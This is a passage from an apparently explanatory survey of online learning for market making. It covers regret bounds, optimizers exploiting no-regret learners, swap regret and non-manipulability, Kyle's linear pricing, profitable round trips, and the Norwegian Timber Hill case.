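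| Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) | Never | Adversarial | Adversarial but smooth | T^(2/3) |
| Maran and Restelli (2026) | If no trade occurs | Random or mean-reverting | Random | √T |
| Maran and Restelli (2026) | If no trade occurs | Adversarial, fixed in advance | Random | T^(2/3) |
| Vischi and colleagues (2026) | If no trade occurs | Adversarial, adaptive | Random | √T |
| Vischi and colleagues (2026) | Always | Adversarial | Adversarial | T |

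The 2024 results support the idea that uninformed traders make a market maker's job possible. If valuations are independent of market prices, the traders know nothing about where the price is going, and the maker can learn. If valuations may be related to prices, learning can be impossible even when every round is drawn from the same distribution. Learning becomes possible again if the valuations are smooth, meaning spread out rather than concentrated at particular prices.

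Maran and Restelli (2026), in *Online Market Making and the Value of Observing the Order Book*, gave the maker more information by letting it see the trader's valuation when no trade occurs, much as a real maker sees orders waiting in the book. The maker therefore learns more from wide quotes, but earns nothing when nobody accepts them. For random prices, their algorithm starts with a bid of 0 and an ask of 1 and narrows the spread only when the data rule out the outermost quotes.

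In *Optimal Regret for Online Market Making with Limit Order Book*, Vischi, Stradi and Marchesi (2026) improved the regret rate for adversarial prices to √T. Their simplest algorithm is for a maker that sees the valuation after every round, and it runs one copy of Hedge for the bid and another for the ask. Each copy chooses from a grid of about √T prices, or roughly 1,000 for a million rounds. If the bid comes out above the ask, the maker swaps them, which never lowers its profit.

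With order-book information, the maker uses a version of EXP3 instead. After every round, it can work out what each price between its two quotes would have earned. If no trade occurs, the maker sees the valuation itself. If the trader sells, the valuation is at or below the bid, and therefore at or below every price between the quotes. Because each round gives the maker information about many prices, it learns almost as fast as if it saw everything.

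These bounds also limit how much money the maker can lose. A maker that always bids 0 and asks 1 never loses, so the best fixed pair of quotes earns at least zero, and the learner can lose at most its regret. For the two copies of Hedge, the terms in Vischi and colleagues' proof add up to a regret bound of about 23,000 over a million rounds, with 99% confidence. If 0 and 1 stand for prices a dollar apart, the bound is 2.3 cents per round. The spread in the order book at the start was 3 cents, so the bound would allow losses almost as large as the spread. Over 100 million rounds, it would be about a quarter of a cent per round.

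### When the adversary controls both prices and valuations

Vischi and colleagues also proved that if an adversary chooses both market prices and valuations, regret can be at least T/6, even if the maker sees everything afterwards. Their adversary starts with the interval from 1/3 to 2/3. In each round, it randomly keeps either the left or the right third of the current interval. The trader's valuation is then either the lower end of that third, with a market price of 1, or the upper end, with a market price of 0.

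Anyone who knew the final, tiny interval could place both quotes inside it and profit from every trader, earning about 1/2 per round. The learner doesn't know which third will survive next, and can earn at most 1/3 per round on average.

This theorem is less alarming than it looks, because an opponent seeking profit would have no reason to behave like the adversary. The large regret would be missed profit. A maker that knew how the adversary worked could earn about 1/4 per round by quoting near the ends of the current interval, and the traders who accepted its quotes would lose money.

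The proof also needs unlimited precision. On an exchange with 1,000 price steps between 0 and 1, the interval is narrower than one step after six rounds. Such an exchange has only about 500,000 possible pairs of quotes, and a maker that sees every valuation could run Hedge on all of them. Its regret over a million rounds would be at most about 5,100, whatever prices and valuations the adversary chose. The bound would be weaker if the maker had less information.

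### Orders that stay open

In the models above, a quote expires after one round. *Regret Bounds for Market Making with Persistent Orders* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2026) studies orders that stay open until they execute and that the maker can't cancel. In the basic version, the maker posts one ask per round. When the exchange price reaches an ask, the maker sells a unit and immediately buys one on a second market to close its position. An ask at price *a* earns *a* minus the second market's price at execution, or nothing if it never executes.

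The maker uses a simple rule. If the last exchange price p was above the last price m on the second market, its ask in round t is m + (1 − 1/t)(p − m), slightly below p. Otherwise it asks m. Its regret is at most

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T) + E₁ + 2E₂.

The sum in parentheses is only about 14 for a million rounds. E₁ measures exposure to the exchange price by adding up, over all rounds, the difference between the highest price from then on and the current price. E₂ measures exposure to the second market by adding up the largest later change from each round's price. A harder benchmark uses the best ask for each round, chosen separately with full knowledge of future prices. With a slightly different rule, the maker can limit its regret against this benchmark to about 3,000 plus the same exposure terms.

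This rule involves no randomness, so an opponent can predict every quote. The bound still holds, because it covers every possible sequence of prices. But the opponent may be able to make the exposure terms large. Suppose the exchange price is 0.49 and the second market's price is 0.50 for 1,000 rounds. The maker accumulates 1,000 open asks at 0.50. If both prices then jump to 0.60, all the asks execute, and the maker loses 0.10 on each, or 100 in total. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that no rule can avoid this kind of dependence on exposure. In practice, a maker could cancel old orders. They name cancellation, along with limits on inventory and liquidity, as the next step for the theory.

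### The maker's own effect on prices

All of these market-making bounds measure external regret rather than policy regret, because they compare the maker with a benchmark that faces the same market prices. Vischi and colleagues let an adversary choose prices in response to the maker's past quotes, but even they don't account for how prices would have changed if the maker had quoted differently.

For example, suppose a maker sells one unit per round at 0.52 and buys it back on another market. The price there would be 0.50 without the maker, but the maker's purchases keep it at 0.515, so the maker earns 0.005 per round. An ask of 0.54 would attract half as many customers and, at the same buyback price of 0.515, earn 0.0125 per round. But the maker would also buy back half as much. If its price impact is proportional to its purchases, the buyback price would be 0.5075 and its profit 0.01625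 per round. External regret holds the buyback price at 0.515, so it omits the additional 0.00375 per round, or 3,750 over a million rounds.

The benchmark can also be too optimistic. A quote that looks profitable at past prices might have led rivals to change their own quotes, as in the example of the copying rival. Oberle and colleagues trained market makers that learned to follow a rival's quotes, so such reactions are plausible among learning programs.

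If other traders' reactions fade within ten rounds, a maker could use batches to limit its policy regret. But if rewards ranged over a dollar, the bound of 0.22 per round in the earlier example would be 22 cents, and reducing it to 1 cent would take about 11 billion rounds. Arora's method is guaranteed to learn faster only against opponents whose way of reacting stays fixed.

Low regret also does not limit what an opponent can earn. Anyone who knows that a maker uses Hedge and sees the same prices and orders can calculate its weights, predict how they will change and plan trades around them. Meeting a stronger benchmark, such as low swap regret, prevents some of these plans from working.

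## How an opponent can exploit a learning rule, and which rules prevent it

An optimizer is an opponent that knows or infers how a learner updates and uses this to plan its own moves. The baseline for judging whether it is exploiting the learner is what it could earn against a player who doesn't learn but responds as well as possible.

The usual baseline takes its name from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. Suppose the optimizer commits to a fixed strategy, possibly a random one such as "buy with probability 30%", and the other player chooses the best response to it. The Stackelberg value is the most the optimizer can earn per round this way:

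V = max u(α, b), over all strategies α and all actions b that are best responses to α,

where u is the optimizer's payoff. If the other player has several best responses, the definition assumes it picks the one the optimizer prefers.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that an optimizer can earn almost V per round from any learner that has no external regret. The optimizer plays its Stackelberg strategy in every round, adjusted slightly so that the response it wants is strictly the best one. The learner soon settles on that response, because it would build up regret if it kept doing anything else. The concern for a designer is an optimizer that earns more than V by changing its strategy over time.

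### Steering a learner that follows averages

Hedge, EXP3 and many other standard algorithms are mean-based, meaning they rarely choose an action whose total reward so far is well below another's. More precisely, if an action's total reward trails another's by more than γT, the algorithm chooses that action with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds T grows.

Deng and colleagues constructed a game in which this habit hurts the learner. In each cell below, the first number is the optimizer's payoff and the second is the learner's. The 0.1 stands for any small positive reward.

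| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Optimizer plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, which earns it 2. But if it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the optimizer loses 2. If it commits to playing Bottom at most half the time, it can't average more than 0 whatever the learner does, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

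Suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and the learner uses the simplest mean-based rule, always choosing the action with the highest total payoff so far. The optimizer plays Top for the first 500 rounds and Bottom for the last 500.

| Rounds | Optimizer | Learner | Optimizer earns | Learner earns | Mid would have earned the learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50 | −500 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −50 | 50 |
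| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | 0 | 450 |
| Total | | | 900 | 0 | 0 |

In the first half, Left gains a lead of 50 while Mid falls to −500. After the switch to Bottom, Left loses its lead within 50 rounds and the learner moves to Right. Mid is now the best action in every round, but it needs all 500 remaining rounds to recover its earlier losses. The optimizer earns 0.9 per round, and would earn closer to 1 if the reward of 0.1 were smaller.

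Hedge changes its behavior more gradually. When it uses the learning rate that minimizes its regret bound, the optimizer gets about 0.57 per round over 1,000 rounds and 0.86 over 100,000. The same plan works against every mean-based algorithm, so the optimizer doesn't have to watch the learner or know which one it uses.

The learner's external regret does not reveal the problem. It earned 0 in total, and the best fixed actions, Mid and Right, would also have earned 0. Its external regret is therefore zero. Swap regret is how much the learner would have gained by replacing each action, wherever it was used, with a chosen alternative:

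S(T) = max Σ [uₜ(π(aₜ)) − uₜ(aₜ)], over all rules π that assign a replacement to each action.

The learner would have earned 450 more if it had played Mid every time it played Right and still played Left when it did. Its swap regret is therefore 450, or 0.45 per round. External regret misses this gain because it compares the learner's earnings only with those from playing the same action in all 1,000 rounds, and Mid did badly in 500 of them.

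Deng and colleagues look for the most profitable plan against a mean-based learner by treating the learner's totals for its N actions as a point in N-dimensional space. The space divides into regions, one for each action that could have the highest total, and the optimizer steers the point from region to region. They left open how to compute the best path, but a simple two-phase plan beats the Stackelberg value here.

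In this game the optimizer's gain doesn't reduce the learner's payoff, which would also have been 0 if the optimizer had played its Stackelberg strategy. But a learner that is buying something can lose money.

### Selling to a buyer that learns

Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, study a seller who offers one item per round to the same buyer. The buyer's value changes at random each round. In their example it is 1/4 half the time, 1/2 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time, so the average is 1/2. The seller knows these probabilities but not the value in any particular round. With a fixed price, the seller can earn at most 1/4 per round, or 300 over 1,200 rounds, either by charging 1/4 and always selling or by charging 1/2 or 1 and selling less often.

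The buyer runs a mean-based algorithm, with a separate set of totals for each of the three values. In each round it can bid 1 to get the item or bid 0 to go without. The seller charges nothing for the item in the first 600 rounds and 1 in the last 600.

- When its value is 1, the buyer bids 1 throughout, since it never pays more than the item is worth to it.
- When its value is 1/2, it gains 1/2 each time in the first half and loses 1/2 each time in the second. Its total for bidding 1 reaches zero only at the very end, so it keeps buying.
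- When its value is 1/4, it gains 1/4 each time in the first half and then loses 3/4 each time. Its total reaches zero around round 800, and it stops buying.

From round 601 to round 800, the buyer pays 1 every time, which brings in 200. In the last 400 rounds, it pays 1 only half the time, which brings in another 200. The seller earns 400 instead of 300, even though it gave the item away for half the game.

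This version still leaves the buyer with a surplus of 150, all from free items that it valued at 1. To take almost all of that surplus, the seller offers more bids. Each is a bargain for a while and then a bad deal, and the seller times these periods so that the buyer always finds some bid attractive but ends up with almost no surplus. Braverman and colleagues prove that the seller can bring its revenue arbitrarily close to the full value of the items, which is 600 in this example. The scheme works whatever the probabilities of the buyer's values.

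Braverman and colleagues argue that paying 1 for something worth 1/2 is an obvious mistake only to someone who knows the seller's plan. The buyer can't tell whether the high price is permanent or a temporary anomaly, and bidding 1 has been a good choice according to the average it relies on.

The scheme depends on luring the buyer into bidding more than the item is worth to it. A buyer that rules out such bids is safer, but the seller can still exploit it. Suppose that a bid of 1/2 always wins and costs 1/2, while a bid of 1/4 wins only after the first 400 rounds and then costs 1/4. When its value is 1, the buyer keeps paying 1/2 until the end, because the total payoff from that bid began growing 400 rounds earlier and stays higher. The seller earns 350. In general, the seller's best scheme against this more cautious buyer is to lower the minimum bid over time and charge winners what they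 bid.

*Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the main result to any number of mean-based buyers whose values are drawn independently from the same distribution. This is harder for the seller because collecting the full value requires giving each item to whoever values it most, so the buyers' bids must reveal their values. The seller therefore alternates between two kinds of period. In one, it runs a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, which makes it best to bid one's true value. In the other, it adds surcharges to the same auction to take back what the buyers gained earlier. The buyers keep bidding because their total payoffs so far still look good.

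Cai and colleagues call their auction impractical and don't intend it as a guide for sellers, but the weakness it exploits also exists in practice. Braverman and colleagues cite a study of Bing's advertising auctions in which most bidders behaved as if they had low regret. They also note that search engines rarely publish how they set minimum bids, so even a company that is the only one bidding on its own name may face a seller that adapts to its past bids.

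### When steering gains nothing

Deng and colleagues found three conditions, any one of which keeps the optimizer from earning more than its Stackelberg value per round in a long game.

In a constant-sum game, where the two players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, having no external regret is enough to protect the learner from exploitation. Over the whole game, the learner earns at least about as much as it would have earned by playing its best response to how often the optimizer used each action. The optimizer gets the rest, so it can't do much better than if it had announced those frequencies in advance and let the learner respond.

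Having no external regret is also enough when the learner has **only two actions**. With actions A and B, the learner can replace A with B, replace B with A, or exchange the two. The first two replacements amount to always playing B or always playing A, and low external regret means neither would gain much. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the other two gains, so it can't be large either. The learner therefore also has low swap regret.

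For example, suppose a trading program sends one order per round to either of two dealers. Dealer B always charges 1 cent. Dealer A can charge just under 1 cent and earn almost 1,000 cents in 1,000 rounds. It could also charge nothing for 500 rounds and then 2 cents, but a program that compares total charges would switch to B as soon as A's total reached what B would have charged, so A would earn its income later without earning more.

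**No swap regret** protects a learner with any number of actions in any two-player game of the kind in the table above. If we group the rounds by the learner's action, low swap regret means that its action in each sizeable group must be close to a best response to the optimizer's average behavior in that group. By definition, the optimizer can't earn more than V per round when the learner best-responds, so this limit holds in every group and therefore over the whole game. In the game with Left, Mid and Right, the optimizer always played Bottom when the learner played Right. A learner with low swap regret would switch from Right to Mid, and the optimizer would start losing 2 per round.

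Blum and Mansour showed in 2005 how to turn an ordinary no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret. The learner runs one copy of Hedge for each action, and each copy assigns probabilities to the actions that could be played in place of its own. Suppose a market maker's copy for the narrow spread assigns 20% probability to switching to wide, and its copy for the wide spread assigns 30% to switching to narrow. The maker then quotes narrow 60% of the time and wide 40%, because the switches in the two directions balance (0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4 × 0.3) and applying them would leave its behavior unchanged. After each round, the learner updates each copy with the rewards multiplied by the probability of that copy's action.

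With this protection, the regret bound per round is still fairly small. With K actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the copies' regret bounds add up to √(TK ln K / 2) over T rounds. For ten actions and a million rounds, this is about 3,400, or 0.0034 per round, compared with 1,073 in total for Hedge's external regret bound.

### Which of these conditions a market meets

When a speculator and a market maker trade an asset whose value will soon be known, they play a nearly constant-sum game. Hedge would protect the maker from manipulation in that game, but the maker also depends on noise traders, who make the game general-sum. If two market makers compete for noise traders' orders, their combined profit depends on their quotes. In the earlier example of the copying rival, if the rival earned as much as the learner, their combined profit was 6 cents per round when both quoted wide and 2 cents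 when both quoted narrow.

Private values have a similar effect, since the airline and the seller in the earlier example had $10 to divide only if they traded. The seller in Braverman and colleagues' paper exploits this kind of surplus.

Few trading programs have only two actions. A market maker that can choose among 20 bids and 20 asks has 400 actions. Even a program with two actions loses the protection if it has private information, as the buyer in the 1,200-round example shows. That buyer could only bid 0 or 1, but its bid depended on how much it valued the item, so it was choosing among eight policies, such as "bid 1 only if the item is worth at least 1/2".

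That leaves low swap regret, the only condition a learner can meet just by choosing its algorithm. But the guarantee above applies to two players who play the same game every round, with no private information. Markets usually have more than two traders, and those traders usually have some private information.

### Menus of long-run outcomes

A learner that commits to an algorithm in effect gives the optimizer a set of outcomes to choose from. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) uses this idea to compare algorithms, summarizing a long game by how often each pair of actions occurred. In the 1,000-round example, the players chose Top and Left 50% of the time, Bottom and Left 5%, and Bottom and Right 45%. These frequencies are enough to calculate both players' average payoffs and the learner's external and swap regret, none of which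 depend on the order of the rounds.

An algorithm's menu is the set of all such summaries that an optimizer can bring about in the long run, and all mixtures of them. The optimizer picks the one that gives it the highest payoff. If the learner has no swap regret, every item on its menu is a mixture of outcomes in which the optimizer plays some fixed strategy and the learner best-responds. The best of these gives the optimizer its Stackelberg value, so it gains nothing by varying its strategy. A learning rule is non-manipulable if the optimizer can't gain by varying its strategy, whatever its payoffs are.

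The menu of every no-regret algorithm includes all these outcomes, because the optimizer can always play a fixed strategy and wait for the learner to find the best response. All algorithms with no swap regret therefore share the same menu, which is the smallest that any no-regret algorithm can have. So in two-player games without private information, no stricter version of regret would take further options away from the optimizer.

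The converse also holds: a no-regret algorithm that is non-manipulable must have no swap regret. Suppose the algorithm's menu contained an outcome outside the smallest menu. Because the smallest menu is convex, a flat boundary separates it from that outcome. An optimizer whose payoff increases across the boundary toward the outcome would prefer it to anything it could get with a fixed strategy, so that optimizer could manipulate the learner.

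These results describe the limit of a very long game. Over a limited number of rounds, the distance between the actual frequencies and the smallest menu is a better measure of safety than swap regret, which is in units of the learner's payoff. If two of the learner's actions give it nearly the same payoff but give the optimizer very different payoffs, the learner can have almost no swap regret and still give the optimizer a large gain. If both players have ten actions and the optimizer's payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the optimizer's extra gain per round is at most ten times the distance to the smallest menu.

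A manipulable rule sometimes earns the learner more than a non-manipulable one. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite work on contracts in which both sides do better if the learner is manipulable. But they prove that no algorithm does at least as well as a no-swap-regret algorithm against every optimizer and better against some. Hedge lacks this property, because in some games another algorithm does at least as well as Hedge in the long run against every optimizer and better against some.

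A learner with some idea of its opponent's aims could start from the smallest menu and add outcomes that would suit both itself and the opponent it expects, while keeping its no-regret guarantee in case it is wrong. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, construct nearly optimal algorithms for a learner that knows the probability of each possible set of opponent payoffs. A market maker might estimate these probabilities from past trades, though a mistaken estimate would weaken the result.

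### Private information

The usual definition of swap regret is too weak for a learner with private information. In the 1,200-round example, the buyer had no swap regret at any of its three values. For example, when its value was 1/2, it always bid 1 and broke even, and always bidding 0 would also have earned it nothing. The seller still took 400 from it rather than 300.

Comparing whole policies reveals the loss. In the last 400 rounds, the buyer bid 1 whenever its value was 1/2 or 1. If it had bid 1 only when its value was 1, it would have saved 1/2 in each of about 100 rounds, or 50 in total. Braverman and colleagues designed a rule under which the buyer makes this kind of comparison by also checking, for each value, how it would have done by behaving as if its value were lower. Over time, its purchases and payments satisfy the same conditions as in an auction where nobody gains by misreporting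 a value. In such an auction, the seller can't earn more from a single buyer than with the best fixed price. If several buyers use the rule, the seller's best plan is again to run the same optimal auction in every round.

That rule is specific to auctions. A general approach is to treat every policy as an action and run an ordinary algorithm with no swap regret, but a learner with ten possible values and ten possible bids has ten billion policies. In *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem for two-player games with private information and for games in which players make several moves in sequence.

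They define a new quantity, profile swap regret. The average record of play can be split into parts, in each of which the learner uses one policy and the optimizer one strategy. Profile swap regret is the total the learner would have gained by best-responding in each part, using the split that makes this total smallest. They prove that an algorithm is non-manipulable in these games exactly when this quantity grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. They also give an efficient algorithm that keeps it to the order of √T, so the optimizer's average extra gain shrinks toward zero.

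Profile swap regret is much harder to measure than to keep low. Calculating it from a given record of play is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method exists under standard assumptions. A firm could therefore run a protected program and still have no practical way to calculate, from an unprotected program's trading record, exactly how much profile swap regret that program had.

The learner must also see what its opponent does. If it sees only what each of its own policies would have earned, it needs to keep a stricter form of regret low to be safe in every game. On an anonymous exchange, a learner sees orders and prices but often can't tell which of them came from the same trader, so it may be in this weaker position.

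### Several learners at once

In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) consider an online marketplace where several sellers use learning algorithms to set prices. The marketplace's owner sees all their data and can adjust the marketplace's rules to take as much of their profit as possible. The paper shows that the owner may be able to manipulate the sellers as a group even if each of them has no swap regret.

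In their example, two learners and an optimizer each choose 0 or 1 in every round. Each learner earns 1 if it matches the optimizer. The optimizer earns 1 if the learners differ, much as an arbitrageur profits when two market makers quote different prices. Both learners use Blum and Mansour's method.

If the optimizer alternates between 0 and 1, neither learner develops a preference for either number. Both choose almost evenly at random, so they differ about half the time. If the optimizer flips a fair coin in each round, one number will by chance come up more often. Both learners then lean toward the same number, so they differ less often. A biased coin would make them agree even more. The optimizer therefore does better with a pattern that changes from round to round than with any fixed strategy, and learners that allow this are called jointly manipulable.

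The proof guarantees the optimizer an advantage of only about 0.00001 per round, although the actual advantage in a long game is nearer 0.015. The learners lose nothing, since they match the optimizer half the time whether it alternates or flips a fair coin. So the example shows that individual guarantees don't imply a joint one, but not that the damage is large. Collina and colleagues value non-manipulability mainly for its simplicity, because an optimizer with nothing to gain from changing its strategy over time is much more predictable, even to learners who don't know its objective.

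Having more learners can also hurt the optimizer. A single learner with no regret always lets the optimizer earn about its Stackelberg value, but *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) shows that two learners may not. In one example, the learners earn 1 each if they coordinate in either of two ways, while the optimizer earns 1 from the first way and 0 from the second. The optimizer cannot influence which one they choose. If they start with the second, they have no regret and never switch.

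The learners could avoid joint manipulation by sharing secret random numbers and acting as a single player. Competitors may not trust each other enough for this, and regulators often restrict what they may share. Collina and colleagues therefore designed algorithms for learners that randomize independently. The algorithms aim for a set of outcomes in which the optimizer plays a fixed strategy and the learners respond with a Nash equilibrium among themselves, so that none of them could gain by changing its own behavior. In each round, every learner does the following:

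1. It calculates how far the record of play so far has drifted from this set, and in what direction.
2. It imagines a game in which the learners have their real payoffs, but the optimizer's payoff is for pushing the record further in that direction.
3. It computes a Nash equilibrium of this imaginary game and plays its own part in it.

The optimizer's imagined strategy already increases the drift as fast as possible, so the real optimizer can't increase it any faster. The distance between the record and the target set is then at most √(2/T), or about 0.0014 after a million rounds. With one further modification, the learners are jointly non-manipulable, and each still has no swap regret.

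These algorithms would be hard for competing firms to use, because every learner has to know the others' payoffs and all must compute the same equilibrium in every round. Collina and colleagues allow for a learner that stops cooperating. The others switch permanently to a standard algorithm with no swap regret if their earnings fall too far below what they should have earned. This preserves their individual guarantees but not the joint one.

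Computation is a more basic obstacle. Nobody knows an efficient way to find a Nash equilibrium in every game, and Collina and colleagues prove that jointly non-manipulable learners with no regret must find approximate equilibria. In their proof, two learners play an arbitrary two-player game alongside an optimizer, which sees their probabilities in each round and can choose to receive whatever one of them would gain by switching to a better action. The optimizer profits when the learners are far from an equilibrium. Jointly non-manipulable learners with no regret must hold its average profit close to zero, so they must be close to an equilibrium in most rounds. If such learners could be run efficiently, they would find approximate equilibria efficiently, which complexity theorists generally believe is impossible.

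This rules out a method that is fast for every game, but a fast method may still exist for a particular kind of market. Finding an equilibrium is often feasible when there are few players and actions. Collina and colleagues cite several recent papers on repeated auctions of a single item, in which efficient algorithms give bidders both low regret and protection from manipulation. The algorithms can do this because the auction's rules and the seller's aim are known. A designer who also controls how prices are set may be able to choose a pricing rule that makes manipulation unprofitable.

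## Pricing rules that leave no profit in manipulation

A market maker decides how its prices respond to orders. If it can choose a pricing rule that makes pushing the price up and back down cost an opponent at least as much as it brings in, the opponent gains nothing from manipulation, however well it plans.

### Quotes that allow for the next trade

In the earlier example based on Glosten and Milgrom's model, each quote reflected what the maker would infer if a trader accepted it. The resulting spread of $4 covered the maker's losses to the 20% of traders who were informed. If 40% were informed, the spread would have to be $8.

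These quotes also protect the maker from an uninformed trader who tries to mislead it, for example by buying two units and selling them again before anyone else trades.

| Trade | Price | Maker's estimate of the value afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | $102.00 | $102.00 |
| Buy | $103.85 | $103.85 |
| Sell | $102.00 | $102.00 |
| Sell | $100.00 | $100.00 |

The trader pays $205.85 and gets back $202. Its loss of $3.85 equals the amount by which it raised the maker's estimate. A longer series of purchases would increase the loss, because every price already includes the effect of the trade.

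Glosten and Milgrom point out that this protection can keep a market closed, because if too many informed traders force the maker to stop trading, no trades occur that would reveal what those traders know. They suggest that everyone could be better off if the maker accepted losses on some trades and made up for them on others.

Their model also restricts each order to one unit, so it doesn't show how prices should depend on the size of an order.

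### Kyle's linear price

Kyle lets traders choose any quantity. In the one-round version of the model, the asset's value v is normally distributed with mean p₀ and standard deviation σᵥ. Noise traders send a total order u, which has mean zero and standard deviation σᵤ. The insider, who knows v but not u, orders x shares. The market makers see only the combined order, y = x + u, and set the price to the asset's expected value given y.

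Kyle looks for an equilibrium in which the price is linear in total order flow, p = p₀ + λy. Here λ is the price impact per share. The solution takes three steps:

1. The insider expects the noise traders' orders to cancel out, so its expected profit is (v − p₀ − λx)x. This is highest when x = β(v − p₀), with β = 1/(2λ).
2. The makers' best forecast of v from y has a slope equal to the covariance of v and y divided by the variance of y. This gives λ = βσᵥ² / (β²σᵥ² + σᵤ²).
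3. Combining the two equations gives λ = σᵥ/(2σᵤ) and β = σᵤ/σᵥ.

Suppose the asset is worth $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $10, and the noise traders' total order has a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. Then λ is $0.005 per share, and the insider trades 100 shares for every dollar by which the value differs from $100. If the value is $110, the insider buys 1,000 shares. If the noise traders' orders cancel out, the price is $105 and the insider earns $5,000. If the noise traders buy 400 shares on balance, the price is $107 and the insider earns $3,000.

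Over all possible values, the insider earns an average of σᵥσᵤ/2, or $5,000, per round. The noise traders lose the same amount, and the makers break even.

The makers break even only if they are right about the size of the noise traders' orders. If those orders are half as large as the makers assume, the noise traders lose an average of only $1,250 per round at the same λ. The insider still earns $5,000, so the makers lose $3,750.

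### Round trips

A round trip is a sequence of trades that adds up to zero shares. It is profitable, in the sense used here, if a trader without any information can expect to make money from it through its own price impact. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, state the definition, which comes from Huberman and Stanzl (2004), as

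Σ vₜ = 0 and E[−Σ vₜpₜ] > 0,

where vₜ is the number of shares the trader buys at time t (negative for a sale) and pₜ is the price at which the order executes.

Suppose a maker's quote starts at $100.00 and moves by $0.10 with every trade, whatever its size. Each order executes at the average of the quote before and after it. A trader makes ten purchases of 100 shares and then one sale of 1,000. The table compares this rule with one that moves the quote by $0.001 per share.

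| | $0.10 per trade | $0.001 per share |
|---|---|---|
| Prices of the ten purchases | $100.05 to $100.95 | $100.05 to $100.95 |
| Total cost | $100,500 | $100,500 |
| Quote before the sale | $101.00 | $101.00 |
| Quote after the sale | $100.90 | $100.00 |
| Price of the sale | $100.95 | $100.50 |
| Proceeds | $100,950 | $100,500 |
| Profit | $450 | $0 |

The purchases raise the quote by a dollar under both rules, but the sale lowers it by the same amount only if price impact is proportional to trade size.

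Other rules fail too. Let f(q) be the impact of an order for q shares, and suppose that purchases and sales of the same size have the same impact. The round trip then earns 5·f(100) − f(1,000)/2 per share. The trader profits if one large order moves the quote less than ten small ones. If the large order moves it more, the trader can reverse the plan by buying 1,000 shares at once and selling them in ten pieces. Both plans are unprofitable only if f(1,000) equals 10·f(100). Since the trader can choose any order size and any number of pieces, f must be proportional to order size to rule out a profit.

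Huberman and Stanzl proved this condition for permanent impact, meaning impact that carries over into all later prices. According to *Price Impact* (2009), Kyle's linear rule is the only one that excludes manipulation if impact is permanent. The result makes several other assumptions:

- The impact of an order depends only on its size, and the rule stays the same over time.
- The trader can split its orders as it likes.
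- Apart from the trader's impact, the price is as likely to rise as to fall.
- The trader cares only about its expected profit, not about risk.

Temporary impact, which affects only the price of the order itself, can make a round trip unprofitable even if permanent impact isn't linear. In the example, an extra cost of 22.5 cents per share on every trade would cancel the $450 profit.

A linear pricing rule can also be manipulated if the maker fills every order at the price quoted before the trade. A trader could buy 1,000 shares at $100, push the quote to $101, and sell them all at that price for a profit of $1,000. Kyle notes that an insider would want to trade unlimited quantities if prices were fixed in advance like this.

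Estimates differ on how close permanent impact in real markets is to linear. *Executing large orders in a microscopic market model* (2009) cites an estimate that it grows as order size to the power of 0.9, plus or minus 0.1, so it could be linear. *Permanent market impact can be nonlinear* (2013) says that most estimates of the power are near 0.5, which is a square root. If the quote in the example moved by $0.01 times the square root of the number of shares, the round trip would earn about $342.

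### Impact that fades or depends on earlier trades

If price impact fades, a manipulator has to trade quickly to profit. Suppose that under the rule of $0.10 per trade, the quote falls halfway back to $100 before the trader sells. The sale then executes at $100.45, and the $450 profit becomes a $50 loss.

Gatheral (2010) extended the theory to impact that decays and showed that how impact grows with trading speed must be compatible with how fast it decays. If impact decays exponentially, losing the same percentage every minute, only linear impact excludes profitable round trips. With nonlinear impact, a trader can profit by trading fast enough. Impact can also decay quickly at first and then ever more slowly, in proportion to t^(−γ), where t is the time since the trade. If such impact grows with the power δ of trading speed, γ + δ must be at least 1 to exclude profitable round trips. Square-root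 impact therefore requires a γ of at least 0.5, so at least half of the impact remaining at time t must be gone by time 4t.

A pricing rule can also be nonlinear without rewarding manipulation if it takes earlier trades into account. In the model from *Permanent market impact can be nonlinear*, the impact of each additional share depends on how many the trader has already bought or sold. The first shares move the price most and later ones less, so the total impact of a large purchase grows roughly with the square root of its size. When the trader sells, the price goes back down the same curve, and the round trip earns nothing. A market maker needs to know which orders came from the same trader to use such a rule, and it often doesn't on an anonymous exchange.

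### The Timber Hill case

Two day traders in Norway found a market maker that used a rule much like the one in the example. Timber Hill, which Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* describes as a unit of Interactive Brokers, ran a program that quoted prices for shares on the Oslo exchange. The judgment by Norges Høyesterett (2012), Norway's Supreme Court, explains that the program changed its quotes after every trade by an amount that didn't depend on the number of shares. The two men didn't know each other, but they exploited it in the same way:

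1. They bought a large block of shares at Timber Hill's ask, and the program raised both its bid and its ask.
2. They bought a few shares at the new ask, fewer than Timber Hill was offering. The program withdrew the rest and raised its quotes again. They repeated this until the bid was high enough.
3. They sold everything back to Timber Hill, in several trades if necessary. The program lowered its quotes as they sold, so the last shares brought in less than the first.

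They also did the reverse, selling first and buying back at a lower price.

Starting with a large block makes the scheme more profitable because the trader buys most of the shares before the price rises. In the earlier example, a trader who bought 1,000 shares in the first purchase instead of 100, and then sold all 1,900 at once, would earn $1,260 instead of $450.

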